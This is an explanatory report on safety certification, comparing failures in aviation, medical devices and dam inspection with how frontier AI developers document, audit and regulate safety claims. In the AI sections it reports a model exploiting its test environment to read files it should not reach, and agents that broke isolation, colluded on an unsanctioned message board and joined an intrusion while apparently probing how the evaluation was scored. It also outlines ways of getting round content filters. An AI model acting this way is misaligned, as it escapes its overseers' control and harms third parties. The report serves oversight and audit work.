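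In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the pilots. For critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating the related safety findings. These provisions closely target the failures over MCAS, but the broader problem of adding new technology to an old design is taking longer to fix. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists as open its recommendation to update the rule on changed aircraft.

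### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in Europe and elsewhere. It appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system so that the implants could carry the CE mark (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the standard. The company had hidden the material from the auditors, and a French court convicted its founder of fraud in 2013.

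PIP became insolvent, so patients turned to the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the EU rules, and it did so in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). According to the European Court of Justice's summary (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not comply.

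This makes the certifier's duty depend on evidence that it has no general duty to look for, so a manufacturer that hides a fraud well also reduces what the certifier must do. The court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim compensation from one, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) observe in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*.

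National courts had already disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability, so whether a patient had a remedy over the same certificate depended on the country. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had ruled by the time of the referral had found in TÜV Rheinland's favour. An appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

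Deeper checking could have stopped PIP. More paperwork or a stricter standard would not have helped, because the rules already prohibited the silicone and the company was willing to falsify its records. An auditor could have bought implants from a hospital and sent them to a laboratory, or compared PIP's purchases with its sales. To use invented figures, if PIP sold 100,000 implants in a year and each held 300 grams of gel, it would have needed 30 tonnes of approved gel, and invoices for only 10 tonnes would have been hard to explain. The equivalent check for Model M is to test the public product without warning, in case the developer showed the auditor one set of filters and gave users another.

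### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. An expert panel estimated that about 9.7 million cubic metres of waste poured out in less than five minutes, BTW Media reported. The most likely cause was liquefaction, in which wet, loose material suddenly loses its strength and flows. Four months before the collapse, TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had confirmed that the dam was stable.

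A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failure. If the required factor were 1.3, a dam at 1.31 and a dam at 2 would receive the same declaration. According to BTW Media, the analyses behind the Brumadinho declaration contained marginal factors of safety and assumptions that depended on the method of calculation, but the declaration gave only a yes or no.

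TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the Brumadinho dam fell short of the required safety factor and used a new, faulty calculation to declare it stable, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had reported drainage problems in March 2018. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* adds that a rival firm had refused to certify the dam, and that TÜV SÜD's inspectors certified it because they feared losing its owner, the mining company Vale, as a client. Fox News (2019), citing the BBC, reported internal emails in which TÜV SÜD staff acknowledged that the dam was unlikely to pass.

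These accounts come from campaign groups and journalists and are not court findings. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In May 2026, prosecutors in Munich said they expected to finish their investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The SEC (2022), the American regulator that polices what listed companies tell investors, also accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). Vale settled the case in 2023 for $55.9 million, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

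If the accounts of the emails are accurate, a longer inspection would not have helped, because the inspectors already knew what it would have revealed. They needed protection from their client. Regulators could have assigned the inspectors, as Gujarat's experiment did with pollution auditors, or required Vale to report that another firm had refused. Better documentation might also have helped. If the declaration had given the factor of safety and the method for each year, an outside engineer could have asked why the method changed just when the dam was about to fail. A rule fixing the method in advance would have left less room to choose a convenient one.

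### Nimrod XV230

A supporter of auditable claims could argue that these accidents followed verdicts whose reasoning was hidden. That explanation fits the loss of a British military aircraft less well, because its safety case listed the hazards and set out the reasoning in writing.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct.

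BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had drawn up the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not finished analysing them, and these included the fatal fire hazard. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a box-ticking exercise, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of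 RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The people who wrote, reviewed and accepted the safety case already believed its conclusion.

The review found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Finding the hazard required a proper look at the duct and the fuel pipes near it, but not more pages or a stricter standard.

The Nimrod case is the strongest evidence against making documentation the target of AI rules. A diligent reader could have found the open hazards in the aircraft's safety case. They were traceable, as auditability requires, but nobody responsible for following them up did so. The safety case would have satisfied a rule that required only traceability. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a claim like the long one about Model M, list its assumptions and hire an independent reviewer, and the public could still be no safer.

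The safety case failed to find a danger that older ways of checking the aircraft had also missed for decades. Engineers had introduced the relevant design flaws in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and earlier incidents should have served as warnings, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The safety case may still have made matters worse, if officials became less watchful because they believed that experts had examined everything.

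### Haddon-Cave's proposals

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He recommended that they be short and easy to understand, and that people who knew the aircraft write them rather than leaving the work to contractors. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind the people writing them that they are "about managing risk, not assuming safety" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

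According to UK MAA (2014), a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name was one of the four it rejected. This was probably a small loss, because renaming the document would not have made anyone read it. Britain addressed the more serious problem in April 2010, after the review, by setting up the Authority, a regulator with its own engineers.

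In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. He was right that attitude matters, but regulators cannot easily require a good one. They can ask the author of a safety case to explain a hazard in person, which someone who has only filled in forms will struggle to do.

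### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem is the safety case method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) contrasts safety cases with other ways of deciding whether to certify a system. Her main objection is that engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather they look for ways the system could cause harm and then design those out.

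An engineer may gather different evidence depending on whether she is asked to support a safety claim or to explain how it could fail. She will probably support the claim that Model M's filters block novices with transcripts in which they did. If she has to explain how a novice might get past the filters, she will start with long conversations, translations and questions split into harmless parts. The resulting documents could have the same headings.

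In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae says Leveson also worries that a regulator who reads a well-organised argument may start to think like its author instead of challenging it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a related danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend most of their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little time making the system safe.

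The Nimrod is a good example of both dangers, but it does not show that arguing for safety caused them. The people responsible thought the aircraft was safe before anyone began writing the safety case, and they might have searched for hazards just as carelessly if that had been their task. A fair test would be to have similar teams assess the same system, some by arguing for its safety and others by looking for hazards, and count the hazards each team found.

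### Replies from supporters of safety cases

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, replied in 2020 that some of the criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after finishing the design. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), citing research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

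Other engineers doubt that the bias is limited to safety cases. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at the University of Bielefeld, asked in the mailing-list discussion why the engineers who make findings for the FAA didn't suffer from it "in spades". Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime.

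The 737 MAX case has since supported Ladkin's view that other regimes face the same bias as safety-case regimes. Boeing's staff made a hopeful assumption about pilots and kept it despite a contrary test, under a certification system that did not depend on a safety case. This suggests that certification does not avoid the bias.

One remedy supporters have proposed is independent challenge, in which a reviewer from outside the project tries to refute the argument. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case exposed serious gaps, which suggests that this can work. But independence is not enough, since the Nimrod also had an independent adviser. The reviewer also needs time, competence and an obligation to report what she read and tested. If she reports no objections, she should have to explain what she tried.

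The author can also record doubts and contrary evidence within the argument. Engineers sometimes call such a doubt a "defeater", because it would defeat the claim if it turned out to be justified. For Model M, an entry might read:

The claim is in doubt because the scripts use published methods, and attackers may know others. A contractor found an unpublished method in three weeks, which is evidence against the claim, although the developer then blocked that method. Whether others exist is still open, since nobody has looked for one since. The claim should not support release until a new team has spent at least six weeks looking.

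Such an entry helps a reviewer know where to start and makes it harder for the developer to claim later that nobody raised the problem. If Boeing had needed to list evidence against its four-second assumption, the ten-second test would have belonged at the top of the list. But a recorded doubt has no effect unless someone has to resolve it before release. The Nimrod kept flying with open hazards on record, which were a kind of recorded doubt.

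Some researchers have tried to quantify the remaining doubt by combining the confidence that each piece of evidence deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of the techniques had usually looked for confirmation, by showing an example that gave a plausible answer, instead of running controlled experiments.

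Written doubts and outside challenge probably improve a safety case, and they cost much less than an accident. The evidence for them is limited, as is the evidence for Leveson's alternative. Habli and colleagues point out that one could ask the same hard questions about whether other safety activities work.

### The cases that nobody investigates

Governments hold inquiries into accidents, not safe flights, so the four cases show how certificates and safety cases can fail but not how often they do. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review began his letter to the FAA by noting that airliners had averaged only one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. A reader who knew about the 737 MAX but not this record might conclude that aircraft certification was worthless.

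Inquiries can also give ordinary faults too much weight. Suppose inspectors reviewed the safety cases of 100 aircraft that had never had a serious accident and found neglected hazards in 60 of them. The Nimrod's safety case would then look typical, and its faults would explain much less about why that aircraft was lost. If the inspectors found neglected hazards in only two, there would be far stronger grounds for blaming the people who wrote the Nimrod's. Regulators could make this comparison by choosing approved safety cases at random and having different engineers examine them as closely as Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod's, before anything has gone wrong.

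## What frontier developers document and what outsiders have checked

Outsiders can examine a frontier developer's safety arguments before an accident happens. The leading companies publish many of these arguments, and a few reviewers have also seen some of the private material behind them.

### The documents

Developers publish a system card, or model card, with a new model, describing how it performed in tests and which safeguards it will run with. Some cards are much more detailed than others. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's.

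A safety framework sets rules for a company's current and future models. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) describes two levels of dangerous capability in OpenAI's framework. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A risk report covers a company's models together, including those that only its own staff use, and estimates how much risk remains after safeguards. A safety case can be a separate document, like Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but developers also build similar arguments into their risk reports.

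Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four smaller claims, which draw on its earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. In two of the four, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

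The numbering lets a critic identify which step she rejects, but she still has to judge whether four modest conclusions add up to a strong one. That depends on whether the lines of evidence fail together, as with Model M's two filters. If each line missed half of all badly misaligned models, the four together would miss one in 16 if their misses were independent, but half if they all missed the same models. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

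### A claim about biological weapons, traced

Readers can try to trace a claim in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to known chemical and biological weapons. It also makes an absence claim, treating the model as not having "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a CB-2 model could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. A model could therefore give a team of experts considerable help and still fall below the CB-2 threshold.

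Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold earlier in 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the old description concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist seems harder than helping a team, so "not CB-2" may rule out less than it used to.

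The evidence for Opus 5.5 is largely a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. The judgment of Opus 5.5 is therefore only as well supported as the judgment of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic held that earlier judgment "with some uncertainty", but the passage on these weapons in the Opus 5.5 summary does not include that phrase.

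*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examined the public evidence for that earlier judgment and agreed with it. But the reviewers found that the judgment depended heavily on a few experts, who concluded that the model lacked strategic judgment and expert-level ideas, and that its technical advice was not well calibrated. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing the model's ability to help with chemical weapons.

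Such a small panel can easily miss something. If one in five qualified experts would find a model good enough to replace a colleague, there is a 51% chance that none of three experts would. With 20 experts, the chance falls to about 1%.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had understated what the model could do. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write). The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. The gap looks even larger at the reviewers' own prices, before counting the processor, because the tokens would cost $50 and the human labour $300 to $750. A low score might therefore reflect a small budget as well as a lack of ability.

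Outside confirmation is the least documented part of the public record. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the organisations that tested the model before release. In the card's summary, Anthropic says that external testing agreed with its conclusion about AI research, but it reports no external testing alongside its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also found no disclosed outside assessment of these risks for that model, which they considered "highly concerning". They proposed giving an assessor all the private data behind the decision and answers to follow-up questions, and cited work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on an earlier Anthropic risk report.

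Anthropic has good reason to keep some details secret, since they could help an attacker. But readers who cannot see what the experts saw need someone else to check it.

### What "the same safeguards" means

Because Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1, the public also depends on its filters. Anthropic writes that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. How strict these are depends on Anthropic's latest changes to them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block "dual-use" work, which can serve medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology.

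The 85% figure does not show how much protection changed. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. If the developer removed only false alarms, the new filter would still catch all 100 dangerous conversations. If the developer removed blocks at random, the new filter would catch about 15. To find out which happened, an auditor would need to run both filters on the same dangerous requests.

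### Scores for safety documents

Several projects assess many such documents at once. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined an earlier generation of cards. It found that benchmarks, which are sets of questions with short answers that software can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

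Epoch AI thought readers could clearly interpret published results only from benchmarks, because readers can usually look at sample questions. Other tests came with too little information to show what a result meant. This gives a developer who wants an auditable card a reason to prefer benchmarks, which is an example of the pressure that Power described.

The best-known scoring project is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, including about training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall does not mean every developer became more secretive. The index also covers much more than safety, and a company can earn points for disclosing a test without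 anyone checking the result.

Samadi's framework assesses safety claims specifically. It scores the document behind a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, each with a weight:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| What the claim covers | 10 |
| Who could cause harm, and how | 12 |
| Evidence about capabilities | 14 |
| Threshold, and what happens when a model reaches it | 12 |
| Safeguards and remaining risk | 18 |
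| Who decided, and who could object | 12 |
| Disclosure, redactions and uncertainty | 10 |
| Monitoring and revision | 12 |

Each score is divided by four and multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up, so a document with full marks gets 100. Samadi tried the method on OpenAI's promise to publish, after "major" deployments, test results and its reasons for releasing the model. The promise scored 3 for what it covers, partly because OpenAI has some discretion over what counts as major. It scored 2 for evidence about capabilities because OpenAI promises results without describing methods.

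Samadi rates confidence in the evidence separately from the total score. Confidence is high if the methods are public and outsiders have seriously challenged or repeated the work. It is medium if readers can inspect the methods but the key evidence is still internal or only partly tested by outsiders. It is low if the claim depends mainly on redacted, unspecified or future evidence. A card with full marks except for a 2 on capability evidence and a 2 on disclosure would score 88, but its confidence label would be medium at best if its key evidence were internal.

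This distinction is the right one, because a company could raise its documentation score just by improving the writing. The weights are a matter of judgment, as Samadi acknowledges, and scorers may disagree about what deserves a 2 or a 3. The category scores are probably more useful than the total, since they show a developer what to fix.

### METR's review of a survey

An outsider with access to private material can sometimes find problems that readers of the public document cannot. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined part of a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

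Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

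Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. It said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate and wrote the final version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would correct the summary.

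METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, and that the survey's title and wording might have biased answers towards low estimates. It added that the argument overlooked models that could speed up AI development dangerously without fully automating research, such as one that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction.

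METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

The review ran from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, details of the follow-up, some results from its monitoring of research speed and an internal review of the report. METR also used material from its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which covered the danger that the same model would covertly undermine people's work. For that review, Anthropic had provided five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

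Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to investigate it deeply. METR also saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its private evidence out of the public report.

METR's independence was limited too. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR hopes to remove the general veto in future. Even an unused veto matters, because it makes a reviewer wonder how critical she can be. However, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review was never published.

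### Tests before release

Government institutes and private evaluators can test the model itself, and some do so before release. Seth and Sankarapu report that voluntary testing has grown at the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. They also see the institutions retreating, citing the British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025 and the replacement of its American counterpart later that year. A name is weak evidence of what an institute tests, and it matters more that the testing is voluntary, because Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use private information.

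Brundage and colleagues describe one attempt to make access easier, in which the UK institute and Anthropic tried out OpenMined's software on secure hardware. This setup could let a tester hide its questions from the developer, so that the developer cannot train the model on them, and let the developer hide the model's parameters from the tester. The trials so far have used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

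Outside testers sometimes find problems while doing other work. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A report of only the model's scores would have left this incident out.

### An investigation after the fact

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

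The exchanges showed that the agents were not isolated, as had been assumed. METR was less certain about motive, but thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. Investigators have to infer motive from what agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. Like an accident inquiry, the investigation cannot show how common such failures are.

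### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes a conflict of interest that affects much of this work. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said some evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

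More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards under which evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic supports.

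Paying evaluators from a common fund may achieve little if companies still choose them, as Duflo and colleagues argued about pollution auditors. The proposal to have several groups evaluate the same model would help, because a mild report would look suspicious beside a harsh one. It would help less if all the groups hoped to be chosen again.

### True findings that mislead

Even when an evaluator is independent and correct, readers can come away with the wrong idea of a company. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole. They describe four kinds, including configuration drift, which can make a result out of date.

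*Portfolio blindness* means examining the best-behaved or most visible system and overlooking a riskier one. For example, an auditor might find that Model M's public product blocks novices but miss an unfiltered version available elsewhere. In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations had run without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

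Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag would not reveal much. Even if 3,000 sampled conversations were all harmless, 1 in 1,000 could still involve misuse, or 133,000 out of 133 million. A better check would be to hide some known dangerous conversations among the rest and see how many the model flags.

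Brundage and colleagues call another kind of error *non-compositional safety*: parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Model M might refuse to explain a whole procedure but answer ten harmless-looking questions in ten separate chats. The claim about single attempts would still be true, even though a user could combine the answers.

A *boundary mismatch* occurs when a company protects its public product better than the systems behind it. If someone stole Model M's parameters, they could run it without the filters, and 3,000 failed attempts to break the filtered product would not show that the unfiltered model is safe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

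### Four levels of assurance

Examining a whole company takes far more time and access than testing one product. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels so that readers can see how much of this examination an auditor has done. The readiness dates and costs are their own estimates from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Ready | Cost |
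|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some private documents | Private tests, limited attempts to defeat safeguards, interviews with key staff | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records | Repeat some company tests, confirm that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
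| 3: High | Several years | Full internals of all models, training data, any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and several independent audit teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

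At level 1, an auditor might conclude that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. She largely trusts the company's statements, so she would miss a gap between its documents and its practice. At level 2, she could confirm that the company had run its tests as described and followed its own release rules, but she could still miss a problem in an area she had not sampled.

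A level 3 auditor has enough access to catch most concealment, including secret training runs above an agreed size. Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest level 4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

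METR's review of the survey was probably closest to level 1. METR saw some private documents of the kind expected at level 2, but it spent seven weeks on one part of one report and accepted Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up. It still found serious faults in the argument. A short review can be good at finding a weak inference or a badly worded question, which are visible in the documents, but it offers much less protection against a company that hides something.

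Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques could undermine even a conclusion at level 3, the highest level.

### Conditional claims

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for making safety claims about AI. It explains why the methods used for aircraft and reactors do not transfer easily. Engineers write a specification for a reactor before they build it, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. Testers often have no agreed correct answer to test against. And a developer may change a model without notifying the businesses that build on it.

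Lee and colleagues distinguish *assertion-based*, *constraint-based* and *capability-based* claims, which can overlap. For Model M, "the product rarely gives novices meaningful help" is an assertion. A constraint would limit that assertion to version 3.2 with both filters on and no laboratory software attached. A capability-based claim might be that the model could not plan the production of a weapon even without the filters. This last claim would be much more valuable if true, because it would still hold if someone stole the model.

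A conditional claim is useful only if someone notices when a condition stops holding. Lee and colleagues propose linking safety cases to live measurements, so that new results update the argument. Under their proposal, developers would use a "builder" tool to assemble the case, government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a "validator" to check its evidence and completeness, and a "registry" would keep approved versions so that overseers could trace changes.

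For Model M, a monitor could automatically suspend the claim if someone switched off a filter. Detecting that attackers had begun to use better methods than those in the test scripts would be harder, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary conversation.

When there is no agreed correct answer, developers often argue instead that a new system is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing system may never have been formally certified either. The argument for Opus 5.5 depends partly on such a comparison, so an auditor should ask when Anthropic last tested a model in the series thoroughly without relying on comparisons with an earlier one.

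### A safety case that the developer approves

In September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. The safety case would then have one of the main powers of a certificate, because the run would have to stop without it.

Unlike a safety case written for release, a safety case for a training run would have to cover an unfinished model. If capabilities emerge during training, a developer cannot test for all of them in advance, so the claim would have to be conditional and short-lived. It might state that the run can safely continue for another two weeks, provided that the model stays isolated from the internet and its scores on specified tests remain below agreed limits. After that, the developer would need a new case based on tests of the partly trained model.

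If a developer approves its own safety case, ISO and IEC call the result a declaration, not a certificate. The developer would still have to write down its reasons, which an auditor could examine. But the developer's own employees would decide whether the argument is good enough, and the developer loses money when training stops.

If an outside body could reject a safety case, the safety case would be much closer to a certificate, as in Britain's offshore oil industry. Rejection would have drawbacks too. Anthropic was evidently satisfied with its own argument about Opus 4.6, but METR would probably have rejected that argument if it had been the regulator and had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR later concluded from other evidence that the risk was very low. A regulator in that position might let training continue for a fixed period under tighter controls while the developer ran a better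 survey.

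## What the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 require

No American law yet gives an outside body the power to reject a frontier developer's safety case. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly require developers to publish their safety claims, and Illinois will also require an auditor to check whether developers keep to them. Proposals in California and Congress would add a judgement on whether a developer's precautions are good enough, and a power to stop a dangerous model. The European Union requires some AI products to pass an assessment before sale but treats frontier models differently.

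The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Instrument | Status | What outsiders check | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Nothing by requirement | Nobody |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed, audits from 2028 | Compliance, yearly | Nobody |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed, not yet fully in effect | Whatever the client commissions | Nobody |
| California expert report | Recommendations | Compliance with state standards, throughout development | The state, in an emergency |
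| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill in committee | Compliance, and adequacy for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Legal requirements, sometimes by a notified body | No sale without conformity assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Documents, with outside evaluation in many cases | European Commission |
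| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | A management system | Nobody |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Internal controls | Nobody |

### Publication in California

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the company decides how much work those assessors do.

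Under SB 53, Model M's developer would have to summarise its biological tests, and the state could fine it for a materially false statement about the risk. The developer would not have to show the 3,000 transcripts to anyone outside the company. The law firm Cooley's commentary *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act, because all three generally require developers to assess and disclose their own handling of risk.

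### An auditor in Illinois

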